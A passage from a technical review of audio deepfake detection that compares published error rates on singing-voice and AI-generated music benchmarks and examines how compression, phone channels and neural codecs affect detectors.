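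The team xieyuankun entered a single detector that combined XLS-R with AASIST, without augmentation. Its EER was 6.90%, well below the baselines' but about three times Qishan's.

Guragain, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Foundation Model Ensembles for the Controlled Singing Voice Deepfake Detection (CtrSVDD)*, describe the I2R-ASTAR system in enough detail to see where the improvement came from. All of these detectors use an AASIST back end, and the scores exclude A14:

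| Version | EER |
|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 9.45% |
| XLS-R | 4.80% |
| XLS-R, RawBoost distortions in parallel | 3.55% |
| WavLM, same distortions | 3.16% |
| WavLM, same distortions, new way of merging layers | 2.70% |
| Five detectors combined | 1.79% |

The pretrained front end made the biggest difference. The type of augmentation also mattered. Applying the RawBoost distortions one after the other raised the XLS-R detector's EER to 5.99%, which was worse than using no augmentation. The benefit of the new layer method is less certain. A second run with a different random seed had an EER of 3.02%, so much of the difference between 3.16% and 2.70% could be chance.

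The best combination, with an EER of 1.79%, included the XLS-R detector that had an EER of 5.99% on its own, but left out the WavLM detector that had 3.16%. A weak detector can improve a combination if its mistakes differ from the others'. But if the team tried combinations until one did well on the test set, the 1.79% is slightly too low.

### Do detectors recognise ACE Studio's fakes or its recordings?

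A14 is the only commercial product in the benchmark, and its scores are the hardest to interpret. The raw-waveform baseline's EER of 19.03% comes from comparing the A14 fakes with all the genuine clips in the evaluation set. After the challenge, Zhang and colleagues compared the A14 fakes with only the genuine clips that Timedomain, the maker of ACE Studio, had supplied. The top eight teams then had EERs between 49.53% and 50.44%, which is no better than guessing.

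Together, the two results suggest that detectors had learned where the clips came from. A detector that can tell ACE Studio's fakes from other people's recordings, but not from Timedomain's own, may be reacting to something all of Timedomain's audio shares, such as its processing. If so, it would reject real singing that Timedomain recorded as readily as a fake.

Zhang and colleagues caution that Timedomain may have processed the genuine clips before supplying them, while the organisers made the fakes with the company's desktop application. The real and fake clips might therefore differ in ways unrelated to synthesis. Nobody outside the company knows what data ACE Studio trained on. The other test generators trained on genuine clips from the other collections, but not on Timedomain's. The organisers think inconsistencies like these probably explain the result, and they had already left both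 the genuine and the fake clips out of the ranking.

There is a more basic problem, which is that the 50% results conflict with the same teams' overall scores. Liu, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Nes2Net*, list the size of the test set with and without Timedomain's genuine clips, and the difference is 2,845 clips. Hurt and Yang count 25,190 fakes from A14. The winner's overall EER, on all the genuine clips and all six generators, was 4.32%. At that threshold:

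- The winner rejected 4.32% of 13,596 genuine clips, or about 587. Even if every one of them was Timedomain's, it rejected at most 587 of 2,845, or 20.6%.
- It accepted 4.32% of 79,173 fakes, or about 3,420. Even if every one of them was from A14, it accepted at most 3,420 of 25,190, or 13.6%.

One error rate rises as the other falls, so the equal error rate (EER), where they meet, can't be higher than the larger of these two numbers. The winner's EER on ACE Studio's real and fake clips alone should therefore be at most 20.6%, but the published figure is 49.67%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 40% for NBU_MISL and less than 28% for each of the other six teams in the top eight.

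The overall scores are probably the correct ones. In their own paper, Guragain and colleagues report 4.76% on all six generators for their best combination, close to the 4.86% that the organisers list for their team. The 50% results may come from a mistake in matching scores to labels, or from a different selection of clips. Mismatched labels would explain why eight detectors all scored within half a point of 50%, but not why two other teams had EERs of 93% and 84%. EERs that high mean that the two teams separated most of the real clips from the fake ones but with the answers reversed.

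Other results also suggest that detectors do not reject everything from Timedomain. Adding the company's genuine clips to a test on A09 to A13 lowers the EER for every detector that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without those clips. For the raw-waveform baseline, it falls from 11.16% to 10.39%. The EER would rise if the detectors rejected everything from Timedomain. They must therefore reject the company's genuine clips less often than other genuine singing.

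Detectors do sometimes learn the source of a recording, but the tests on speech from the US Congress are better evidence of this than the ACE Studio result. The comparison with all the genuine clips gives a safer conclusion about A14. On that test, most of the detectors that Guragain and colleagues built on pretrained speech models had EERs of 12% to 15%, and their best combinations had EERs just under 12%. These results are clearly better than the baseline's 19%, but far worse than their results on the converters.

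### Scores since the challenge

Published scores on CtrSVDD can be hard to compare, because researchers differ on whether to include A14 and Timedomain's genuine clips. This table uses all the genuine clips throughout:

| Detector | A09–A13 | A14 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-waveform baseline (2024) | 10.39% | 19.03% | 13.75% |
| Guragain and colleagues, single detector (2024) | 2.70% | 12.46% | 5.66% |
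| Guragain and colleagues, combination (2024) | 1.79% | 11.84% | 4.76% |
| Fosafer Speech (2024) | – | – | 4.32% |
| Nes2Net-X (2025) | 2.20% | – | – |
| Hurt and Yang, XLS-R (2026) | 5.71% | 11.5–12.5% | – |
| Alethia Large, no singing in training (2026) | – | – | 10.8% |

Nes2Net-X has the best score for a single detector in this table. On the official test, without Timedomain's genuine clips, its EER is 2.48%. It is a back end for WavLM, which describes each moment of audio with 1,024 numbers. Many back ends first compress these to 128 or so, which may discard useful evidence. The basic Nes2Net instead splits the full set into eight groups, $x_1$ to $x_8$, and processes them in order:

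$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = K_2(x_2), \qquad y_i = K_i(x_i + y_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 3, \dots, 8.$$

Each $K_i$ is a small network that splits its own input into eight groups and repeats the procedure. Later groups therefore build on the results of earlier ones, and the final score uses all eight. Nes2Net-X replaces the additions inside each $K_i$ with a learned weighted sum.

Over three runs on the official test, Nes2Net-X had an average EER of 2.51%, compared with 3.36% for an AASIST back end on the same WavLM features. The gain is useful but small compared with the drop from 11.16% to about 3.4% that came with pretrained features and augmented training data. Nes2Net-X did not help much with DiffSinger (A12), where its average EER was 5.24%, slightly worse than the 4.80% of Res2Net, the older design that Nes2Net builds on. Most of the improvement over AASIST was on A11, one of the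 converters.

Liu and colleagues followed the official rules and did not report a score on A14. Excluding A14 makes sense for ranking teams, given the doubts about Timedomain's recordings, but it leaves the benchmark's only commercial generator out of the main results. The 2026 results on A14 are no better than those from 2024, though Hurt and Yang were not trying to set a record. They kept the speech models frozen and used no augmentation, which probably also explains why their EER on the other generators is higher than Nes2Net-X's.

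Hurt and Yang tested whether developers can use the development set to choose a detector. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of two speech models, XLS-R and XEUS, the second of which was trained on over a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages. Across layers 3 to 12 of XEUS, the development EER varied only from 1.2% to 1.7%, while the test EER on A09 to A13 ranged from 7.5% to 15.1%. The layer with the best development score had a test EER of 9.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best layer. Choosing an XLS-R layer by its development score also gave a test EER of 9.8%, when the best layer would have given 5.7%.

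A developer could therefore have reached the 5.71% in the table only by using the test labels. Hurt and Yang couldn't tell whether the development set fails because its fakes are too easy or because they come from the wrong generators. Either way, a CtrSVDD developer who relies on the development set may pick a much worse detector than necessary.

#### Detecting singing after training only on speech

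The Alethia results are a different kind of test, because Zhu and colleagues trained their detectors only on speech. These are the results on the full CtrSVDD evaluation set, with the share of genuine singing that each detector wrongly flagged at a fixed threshold:

| Encoder | EER | Genuine singing flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large | 25.7% | 60.3% |
| WavLM Large | 22.6% | 56.5% |
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters | 22.4% | 36.3% |
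| Alethia Base | 16.7% | 34.8% |
| XLS-R, 1 billion parameters | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| Alethia Large | 10.8% | 15.9% |

The WavLM detector labeled more than half of the real singing as fake, yet its accuracy was 89.8%. Fakes make up 85.3% of the clips, so a detector that called everything fake would have been almost as accurate. Detectors trained on speech seem to mistake many normal features of singing for signs of synthesis. Larger encoders and Alethia's pretraining both reduce this problem.

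Zhu and colleagues point out that Alethia Large beats the CtrSVDD baseline's EER of 13.8%, even though only the baseline trained on singing. But the baseline is weak, and the larger XLS-R beats it too. Training on singing is still well worth doing, since Guragain and colleagues' single WavLM detector, which trained on it, had an EER of 5.66% on the same six generators, about half of Alethia's.

Even so, 10.8% is far better than the near-chance results Xie and colleagues got from speech-trained detectors in 2023. The detectors have improved, with larger encoders and much more varied training data, but the test is also easier in one respect, because CtrSVDD's vocals were never mixed with instruments.

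#### What clean vocals leave out

All the audio in CtrSVDD is sampled at 16 kHz, so it contains no frequencies above 8 kHz. Music is usually sampled at 44.1 kHz or more. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lower rate discards useful evidence. Its detector analyses 44.1 kHz recordings both as a whole and in separate frequency bands, and it clearly outperformed 16 kHz models on singing from the internet. The best possible score on CtrSVDD may therefore understate how well a detector could do with the original files.

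Results on other datasets suggest that CtrSVDD scores may overstate how well detectors work on unfamiliar songs. Fraunhofer AISEC's *SingFox* describes a newer multilingual collection with fakes from voice converters, GANs, diffusion models and systems that generate whole pieces of music from a text prompt. The best detector trained on existing datasets was only 77.84% accurate on this collection, though a badly placed threshold could explain part of the shortfall.

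## What changes when the fake singer is heard in a full song?

A released song mixes the singer's voice with instruments, and an engineer has usually processed the vocals beforehand.

Singing differs from speech in its held notes and wide pitch range, and many singers add vibrato (a regular wobble in pitch). Engineers then correct the pitch, even out the loudness, add artificial echo and layer several takes. Because genuine vocals go through this processing, a detector has to ignore its effects while still catching synthesis.

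Accompaniment can also hide the faint traces a vocoder leaves, since a guitar chord may be far louder at the same frequencies. This should especially affect LFCCs, because each one depends on the total energy of voice and instruments in wide frequency bands.

Researchers often use Demucs, a neural network, to estimate the vocal track from the full song. Some of the instruments remain in the estimate, and some of the voice is lost. Because Demucs produces a new waveform, it may also add artefacts that resemble synthesis to a genuine voice, or remove some of the synthesis artefacts from a fake one.

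### SingFake: from familiar singers to unfamiliar music

For *SingFake*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected songs from websites where people post both real performances and AI covers. The dataset has 28.93 hours of real clips and 29.40 hours of fakes, in five languages, from 40 singers and their AI imitations. Where uploaders named their software, it was mostly a version of So-VITS-SVC. The researchers used Demucs and a voice-activity detector to find the sung passages, then cut each passage from both the full mix and the separated vocals.

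They began with four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on six singers:

| Detector trained on speech | ASVspoof 2019 | Songs, separated vocals | Songs, full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 37.91% | 58.12% |
| Spectrogram + ResNet | 4.57% | 37.65% | 51.87% |
| LFCC + ResNet | 2.41% | 54.88% | 45.12% |
| wav2vec 2.0 + AASIST | 7.03% | 57.26% | 56.75% |

None of these detectors would be useful on songs. Separating the vocals helped two of them, but an EER of 38% is still very poor.

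The researchers then retrained all four on songs by 12 singers and tested them under four conditions:

- **T01** has new songs by Stefanie Sun, a Singaporean singer who is also in the training data.
- **T02** has the six singers from the first experiment, who are absent from the training data.
- **T03** has the T02 clips again, each compressed in four ways (MP3, AAC, Opus and Vorbis).
- **T04** has 17 singers from other websites, performing mostly in Persian and in different musical styles.

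| Retrained detector | Audio | T01 | T02 | T03 | T04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Mix | 7.29% | 11.54% | 17.29% | 38.54% |
| | Vocals | 8.37% | 10.65% | 13.07% | 43.94% |
| Spectrogram + ResNet | Mix | 14.88% | 22.59% | 24.15% | 48.76% |
| | Vocals | 11.86% | 19.69% | 21.54% | 43.94% |
| LFCC + ResNet | Mix | 21.35% | 32.40% | 31.85% | 50.07% |
| | Vocals | 15.88% | 22.56% | 23.62% | 39.27% |
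| wav2vec 2.0 + AASIST | Mix | 4.62% | 8.23% | 13.62% | 42.77% |
| | Vocals | 5.39% | 9.10% | 10.03% | 42.19% |

Training on songs cut the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER on the T02 mixes from 56.75% to 8.23%. Separating the vocals from the instruments helped the LFCC detector most, which makes sense if instruments obscure the features it uses. All four detectors did better on the compressed clips when given separated vocals, so separation helped there despite any artefacts it added.

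Zang and colleagues describe the detectors as robust to compression and suggest this is because the training songs, collected from websites, had already been compressed. This description slightly overstates the robustness of AASIST, whose EER on full mixes rose by half between T02 and T03.

The detectors fail on T04, which changes the language, musical style, website and probably the compression all at once, so the scores can't show which change matters most. Demucs and the voice-activity detector used to prepare the clips also tended to mistake string instruments for voices. Persian music has a lot of strings, so some clips may contain hardly any singing. SingFox, a newer collection listed by Fraunhofer AISEC, may help to separate these causes, because its 113,802 clips cover 20 languages and its six tracks test different kinds of novelty, including language and genre.

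### Does the accompaniment contain any evidence?

In a typical AI cover, someone converts the vocals and puts them back over ordinary instruments, so the accompaniment should contain no trace of synthesis. Some detectors still do better with both the vocals and the accompaniment than with the vocals alone. One is SingGraph, from *Singing Voice Graph Modeling for SingFake Detection* (2024), which uses wav2vec 2.0 for the vocals and MERT, a model pretrained on music, for the instruments.

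*How Does Instrumental Music Help SingFake Detection?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors with and without the accompaniment. Adding the accompaniment lowered SingGraph's EER from 5.24% to 3.77%. Two other detectors improved by a percentage point or less, and the wav2vec 2.0 detector got slightly worse. SingGraph's EER was also 3.77% when the researchers trained it with unrelated music or plain noise instead of the real accompaniment. They conclude that accompaniment works as data augmentation, which forces the detector to rely on the voice.

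The filtering experiments support this. Removing frequencies below 800 Hz from the vocals raised the error sharply, while removing any band from the instruments had little effect. But all these tests used T01, which has one singer and only 370 genuine clips. A difference of 0.3 points corresponds to about one genuine clip, so the claim that unrelated noise works slightly better than real accompaniment is very weak.

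### WildSVDD and the Persian test

Alongside its clean-vocal track, the 2024 singing challenge had a second track, WildSVDD, whose dataset roughly doubled SingFake to 97 singers, with 1,216 genuine songs and 2,007 fakes. According to Zhang and colleagues, Test A has unseen singers, as T02 does, and Test B is the same as T04. Although 65 teams expressed interest, none submitted results. The organisers blame a lack of time and worries about copyright. They could release only links and labels, so each team had to download the songs itself and might end up with slightly different files.

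Zhang and colleagues therefore had only their own baselines to report, all with an AASIST-type back end:

| Front end | Test A, vocals | Test A, mix | Test B, vocals | Test B, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 6.09% | 9.57% | 24.09% | 21.45% |
| Raw waveform | 8.48% | 10.50% | 14.91% | 16.85% |
| MFCC | 19.14% | 17.78% | 23.31% | 22.92% |
| Spectrogram | 20.55% | 27.93% | 24.41% | 30.97% |
| LFCC | 23.25% | 22.60% | 26.94% | 26.82% |
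| Mel-spectrogram | 27.35% | 29.27% | 30.78% | 32.18% |

The raw-waveform detector did much better on the Persian songs than a similar detector did in SingFake, where the EER was 38.54% on mixes and 43.94% on vocals. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the extra training data.

#### Why did XLS-R lose on Test B?

XLS-R did better than the raw waveform on Test A but clearly worse on Test B. One possible reason is that string instruments left in the vocals by Demucs interfere more with a speech encoder. Separation cut XLS-R's error on Test A but raised it on Test B, which fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning made XLS-R depend too much on the singers and recordings in its training data. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that training wav2vec 2.0 on SingFake made it better at identifying speakers and worse at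 recognising words. But Test A has new singers too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The difference may also be partly due to chance. T04 originally had only 166 fakes, so the 9.2-point gap between the two detectors on separated vocals amounts to about 15 fakes. In SingFake, the raw-waveform AASIST beat wav2vec 2.0 on the T04 mixes but lost to it on the vocals. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* lists the official raw-waveform baseline at 26.11% on Test B, not 14.91%. If the 26.11% figure is right, XLS-R didn't lose to that baseline.

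Detectors pretrained on speech can still work on these songs. Several teams later entered WildSVDD through MIREX 2024, an evaluation for music-analysis software, and an entry using the speech-pretrained model WavLM reached 15.32% on Test B.

### Listening above 8 kHz

Most speech encoders, including XLS-R and WavLM, take 16 kHz audio and so have the same 8 kHz limit as CtrSVDD. Chen and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on spectrograms of separated WildSVDD vocals at 44.1 kHz, where frequencies extend to 22.05 kHz. They also trained versions that received only part of the range:

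| Frequencies used | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–22 kHz | 2.31% | 10.79% |
| 0–11 kHz | 2.81% | 22.01% |
| 11–22 kHz | 5.66% | 15.32% |
| 0–5.5 kHz | 6.28% | 27.51% |
| 5.5–11 kHz | 5.05% | 20.82% |
| 11–16.5 kHz | 4.46% | 17.48% |
| 16.5–22 kHz | 16.08% | 29.45% |

The band from 11 to 16.5 kHz was more useful for detection than the lowest band, which contains most of the voice's energy. Audio sampled at 16 kHz lacks that higher band entirely. This result is consistent with the finding that detectors depend on frequencies below 800 Hz, because those detectors used audio sampled at 16 kHz and had no access to the upper bands, and the researchers didn't retrain them after removing the low ones.

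The upper band is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues plausibly argue that generators model high frequencies poorly. But lossy compression also changes them, and fan-made covers may have been compressed differently from official releases, so a detector could be recognising how someone exported the file. Testing genuine and fake songs with the same compression history would help settle this.

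Their full system, Sing-HiResNet, combines a full-range network with specialists for 0–11 kHz and 11–16.5 kHz. These are its results beside those of earlier entries:

| System | Sampling rate | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGraph | 16 kHz | 4.31% | 31.82% |
| WavLM, single detector | 16 kHz | 3.54% | 15.32% |
| Best combination at 16 kHz | 16 kHz | 2.70% | 12.95% |
| UNIBS | 44.1 kHz | 2.38% | 9.81% |
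| Sing-HiResNet, best on Test A | 44.1 kHz | 1.58% | 8.77% |
| Sing-HiResNet, best on Test B | 44.1 kHz | 3.75% | 7.45% |

The gain on Test A looks real but modest. The copy of Test B that Chen and colleagues downloaded has only 91 fakes, so the improvement from 10.79% for their own full-range baseline to 7.45% is about three clips. The 7.45% is also the best of 20 combinations they compared on the test set, and its confidence interval overlaps heavily with the baseline's.

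An EER of 1.58% on songs from the internet is about as good as the 1.65% that won the challenge on clean vocals. This may be partly because So-VITS-SVC made many of the fakes in both, and detectors trained on its output can easily recognise it. Accompaniment seems to hinder a detector trained on songs less than unfamiliar music or an unfamiliar generator does.

### Does one front end work for every kind of sound?

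*From Audio Deepfake Detection to AI-Generated Music Detection* (2024) warns that features from pretrained models work best when the pretraining audio resembles the target. This is a problem for speech models applied to music, because a song contains other sounds as well as a voice.

Das, El Kheir and colleagues, in *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*, tested this at a 2026 conference with speech from ASVspoof 2019, instrumental and other music from FakeMusicCaps, environmental sounds from EnvSDD and the clean vocals of CtrSVDD. They trained each detector on all four together:

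| Front end | Pretrained on | Speech | Music | Environment | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Speech | 0.78% | 18.73% | 43.60% | 8.33% |
| MERT | Music | 2.23% | 1.66% | 24.80% | 26.53% |
| EAT | General audio | 1.14% | 0.17% | 2.80% | 12.26% |
| SPEAR XLarge | Speech and general audio | 0.86% | 0.18% | 10.50% | 8.24% |
| XLS-R + EAT, 18 layers each | Both | 0.74% | 0.02% | 3.32% | 8.16% |

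For unaccompanied singing, a speech encoder worked much better than a music encoder. XLS-R failed on environmental sounds even when trained on examples of them, evidently because its pretraining had not prepared it for them. Combining XLS-R with EAT gave the best average result but hardly improved on XLS-R alone for singing. An XLS-R detector trained only on singing did slightly better than the combination, at 7.21%.

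The XLS-R detector trained only on singing had an EER of 4.2% on speech, while the one trained only on speech had 31.73% on singing. The singing-trained detector also did better on In-the-Wild, with 5.17% against 9.77%. This may be because singing covers much of the variety in ordinary speech. It could equally be because the singing training set, CtrSVDD, has more fakes and more recent generators than the speech training set, ASVspoof 2019.

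The experiment closest to a converted voice over a real band mixed speech with environmental sound and counted a clip as fake if either part was fake. None of the detectors had trained on such mixtures, and good performance on each kind of sound separately did not carry over to them. EAT did best, with an EER of 13.04%, followed by the 18-layer combination at 15.12%, while XLS-R had 33.41%.

### Songs generated from start to finish

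Suno and Udio generate whole songs, including the instruments and usually a voice. This makes "is the song generated?" a separate question from "does the voice imitate a particular singer?":

| Song | Synthetic voice? | Whole song generated? | Imitates a known singer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan converts their own singing into a star's voice, over a real backing track | Yes | No | Yes |
| A generated song with an invented singer | Yes | Yes | No |
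| A generated song in a star's voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A real singer performs over a generated backing track | No | No | No |
| A human impressionist sings with a real band | No | No | Yes |

The detectors in SingFake and WildSVDD address the second column, and detectors for Suno and Udio address the third. Answering the fourth requires comparing the voice with recordings of the singer, for example using a speaker recognition network, but a close match can't show whether software copied the singer or another person sounds similar.

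#### Fingerprints in the spectrum

Comparing real and generated music can be misleading if the two differ in genre, instruments or file format. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer avoided this by passing real music through the decoders that music generators use and comparing the result with the original. *MusicDET* (2026) explains that the two versions have the same musical content and can be stored in the same format, so a detector has to find traces of the decoder.

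Deezer's detector looks for regular patterns in the spectrum, according to *MUSEBENCH* (2026). Upsampling in a decoder can create such patterns. Suppose a layer raises the sampling rate by a factor of *k*, to a new rate $f_s$, by inserting zeros between the existing samples. The new spectrum *U* then repeats itself:

$$U(f) = U\!\left(f + m\,\frac{f_s}{k}\right), \qquad m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

Filters in the network should remove the unwanted copies, but if any trace of them remains, the spectrum has faint peaks at regular intervals. With $f_s$ = 44,100 Hz and *k* = 4, the interval is 11,025 Hz.

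This also suggests that such a detector can fail when peaks appear at unexpected frequencies. Speeding up the song by 5% moves a peak from 11,025 Hz to about 11,576 Hz, where the detector may miss it. A generator with different upsampling layers would produce peaks at other frequencies even without a speed change.

Measured failures fit this account. Cros Vila and colleagues found that resampling Suno and Udio tracks can be enough to affect detectors, according to *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026). In *MUSEBENCH*, equalisation and loudness changes had little effect on the strongest spectrogram detectors, but changes to pitch or timing badly disrupted some detectors, including Deezer's.

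*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes a detector designed to withstand speed changes. Pitch shifting lowered its scores for Suno and Udio tracks, but the AUC stayed very high. This means the detector could still separate real tracks from fake ones, and a new threshold might recover much of the lost performance.

#### New generators and the SONICS detector

SONICS introduces a dataset of full songs from commercial services and a detector, SpecTTTra, designed to use long passages of music. An ordinary transformer cuts a spectrogram into small squares and compares every square with every other. SpecTTTra instead uses one slice for each moment in time and one for each frequency band. A song with 1,000 moments and 10 bands would have 10,000 squares but only 1,010 slices, which reduces the number of comparisons about a hundredfold.

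*IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) collects earlier results for the detector SpecTTTra. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged songs that are fake, was 0.972 on SONICS. It fell to 0.688 on songs from the generator YuE, 0.535 on Riffusion and 0.25 on SkyMusic. F1 depends on the detection threshold and the mix of real and fake songs, so these figures may exaggerate how much worse the detector became at ranking fake songs above real ones.

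Du and colleagues ran a more controlled test on instrumental music from 12 generators. They converted everything to 16 kHz, matched the loudness and used the same five-second window of each track for every detector. These precautions were necessary because, in an earlier version with longer inputs, SpecTTTra had learned to classify short tracks as fake. When the researchers cut human tracks to ten seconds and padded them with silence, it labelled all of them as generated.

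Their own detector, IncrementDET, uses a frozen music encoder and a small linear classifier for each known generator. It flags a track if any of the classifiers gives a score above its threshold. When they left out each generator in turn and tested on it, the average EER was 13.2% for IncrementDET and 27.4% for SpecTTTra. Suno was much harder than average:

| Suno tracks, with Suno absent from training | SpecTTTra | IncrementDET |
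|---|---|---|
| EER | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| Fakes caught at a 5% false alarm rate | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| Fakes caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 11.0% | 9.5% |

IncrementDET had the lower EER but caught fewer Suno tracks at both practical thresholds. With a Suno classifier trained on 25 examples, it caught 57.0% of Suno tracks at the 5% rate, compared with an average of 93.2% across all 12 generators.

Adding classifiers creates another problem, since each one is another chance to flag a human track. Du and colleagues therefore tighten the false alarm rate for each classifier as their number *n* grows. For an overall target α, the rate for each is

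$$\alpha' = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/n}.$$

With 12 classifiers and a 5% target for the overall false alarm rate, the rate allowed for each classifier, α′, is about 0.43%. Without this correction, the overall rate reached 33.6%. With it, the rate stayed below 5% on familiar sources of human music but reached 7.9% on new ones. The stricter thresholds reduced the share of Suno tracks caught from 99.5% to 82.5%, even with 300 Suno examples for training.

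File encoding can still cause this detector to make mistakes. To check for this, Du and colleagues trained classifiers to tell one source of human music from the rest. Most did poorly, as they should, but one identified its source almost perfectly, with an EER of 0.15%, because that source's files were low-bitrate MP3s. A detector trained on such compression only in generated music might flag human tracks after re-encoding. The tests also leave out singing, so they don't show how well IncrementDET would do on the songs that Suno usually produces.

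### What streaming services report

Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that fully AI-generated tracks exceeded half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time in summer 2026. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company was receiving nearly 90,000 of them a day by October. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. The company says its detector can identify tracks from Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and that it can add other generators once it has examples.

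Screening uploads is an easier statistical problem than screening phone calls because so many uploads are fake. If half of the uploads are generated and a detector has a 1% error rate on each class, 99% of the tracks it flags would be generated. But with about 90,000 human tracks arriving in a day, it would also mislabel about 900 of them. Deezer removes flagged tracks from its recommendations, so even a small error rate could hurt many musicians.

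False alarms could also inflate estimates of how many people have fully generated music in their playlists. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had none, while Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined in October. The two figures come from different groups. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, and its errors were independent, a person with 500 human-made tracks would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be about 5%. Without the false alarm rate, it is hard to know how much of the 57% is due to false alarms.

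Deezer plans to let users hide fully generated songs from search results by the end of 2026. The filter won't cover songs made with some AI assistance, which its chief executive says are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand for* (2026). *MUSEBENCH* is more optimistic, reporting that three spectrogram detectors missed between 0% and 4.8% of human compositions that AI models had modified. But a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, and those tracks may contain more generated audio than a song in which only the voice has changed. "I Run", which has a human vocal that its producer converted using Suno, might well pass through Deezer's filter, although it is the kind of song that led to a dispute over imitation.

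## What do phone lines, replay, noise and partial edits do to detection?

Fake speech and singing often change before they reach a detector. Someone may send them over a phone line, upload them to a site that compresses them, or play them through a loudspeaker. Genuine recordings go through the same steps, which can add artefacts that look like signs of synthesis.

| Step | What it can remove or hide | What it can add |
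|---|---|---|
| Resampling or a phone line | All frequencies above a limit | Distortion from the phone network's codec |
| Lossy compression, such as MP3 | Fine detail, especially at high frequencies | Distortion that resembles synthesis |
| Neural codec | Some of the generator's traces | The same decoder traces that codec-based generators leave |
| Noise suppression or restoration | Natural microphone and room noise | Traces of the software that cleaned the speech |
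| Background sound | Faint traces that the sound covers | Noise that a detector may associate with one class |
| Loudspeaker and room | Some high frequencies | Echo like that in a genuine recording |

### Phone lines

By the sampling theorem, audio sampled at $f_s$ can carry frequencies only up to $f_s/2$. A traditional phone call sampled at 8 kHz therefore contains nothing above 4 kHz, and converting it to 16 kHz does not restore the higher frequencies. A detector that relies on traces at 5 or 6 kHz loses them. Many phone channels pass only about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Only eight of the 20 frequency bands in the LFCC calculation described earlier have their centres in that range.

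*SONAR* (2025), a detector paper unrelated to the test set of the same name, lowered the sampling rate of the test clips in steps. The EER rose from about 6% at 16 kHz to nearly 50% at 4 kHz, which removes all sound above 2 kHz. Fine-tuning on audio with matching bandwidth restored most of the accuracy.

Detectors differ in which frequencies they need. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) trained ten detectors on clean vocoder fakes and tested them under 18 kinds of processing. Removing high frequencies badly hurt the LFCC and spectrogram detectors, while the pretrained models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, suffered more from losing low ones. High-pass filters remove low frequencies, so the damage they cause suggests a reliance on low frequencies, although Li and colleagues argue that it shows a reliance on high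 ones. The results also suggest that pretrained detectors should cope better with phone bandwidth.

Calls also pass through codecs. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) tested a simple classifier that uses 36 hand-designed measurements. Its EER rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on speech from unfamiliar codecs. The EER of a version that used only four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but mainly because it was much higher to begin with.

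Little public evidence still exists on how the best commercial detectors handle phone calls. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, Podonos has released two phone versions of its 4,524 test clips, one for landline, older mobile and internet calls and the other for 4G and 5G calls. As of November 2026, Podonos had published no results for either version.

### Compression and noise

Sharma and Wang's VoxENES results show which way processing moves a detector's scores, because they processed only the fakes. If the EER falls, the processing has made the fakes look more fake. If it rises, they look more genuine. These are the EERs that Sharma and Wang report for three of their eight detectors:

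| Processing of the fakes | Spectrogram transformer | AASIST2 | wav2vec 2.0 + AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 54.4% | 41.0% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 31.8% | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 48.4% | 53.7% | 42.5% |
| Down to 8 kHz and back | 29.5% | 59.1% | 37.5% |
| Loud white noise | 17.4% | 67.5% | 32.3% |
| Background chatter | 25.7% | 65.6% | 22.9% |

MP3 compression made the best detector nearly useless. The accuracy of the other two hardly changed, but it was already low. With white noise added, two of the detectors scored the fakes as more fake, while AASIST2 scored them as more genuine, so the kind of error noise causes depends on the detector.

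Li and colleagues processed both real and fake clips, which is a fairer test. They found that most detectors were fairly robust to noise as long as the speech quality stayed acceptable. Compression hurt detection more, even when listeners would barely notice it. They then fine-tuned their most robust detector, w2v-BERT 2.0, on four difficult kinds of processing, including two codecs. This improved its accuracy, most of all on compressed speech.

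### Neural codecs

Neural codecs are a harder case, because many speech generators use them too. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed real and fake clips through seven of these codecs and, for comparison, through conventional ones (MP3, AAC or Opus). The EERs on In-the-Wild include:

| Detector | Original | Conventional, 96 kbps | Conventional, 12 kbps | Neural codecs, average |
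|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R + SLS | 7.5% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| AntiDeepfake, 300 million parameters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 19.3% | 38.4% |
| AntiDeepfake, 2 billion parameters | 1.3% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 27.8% |

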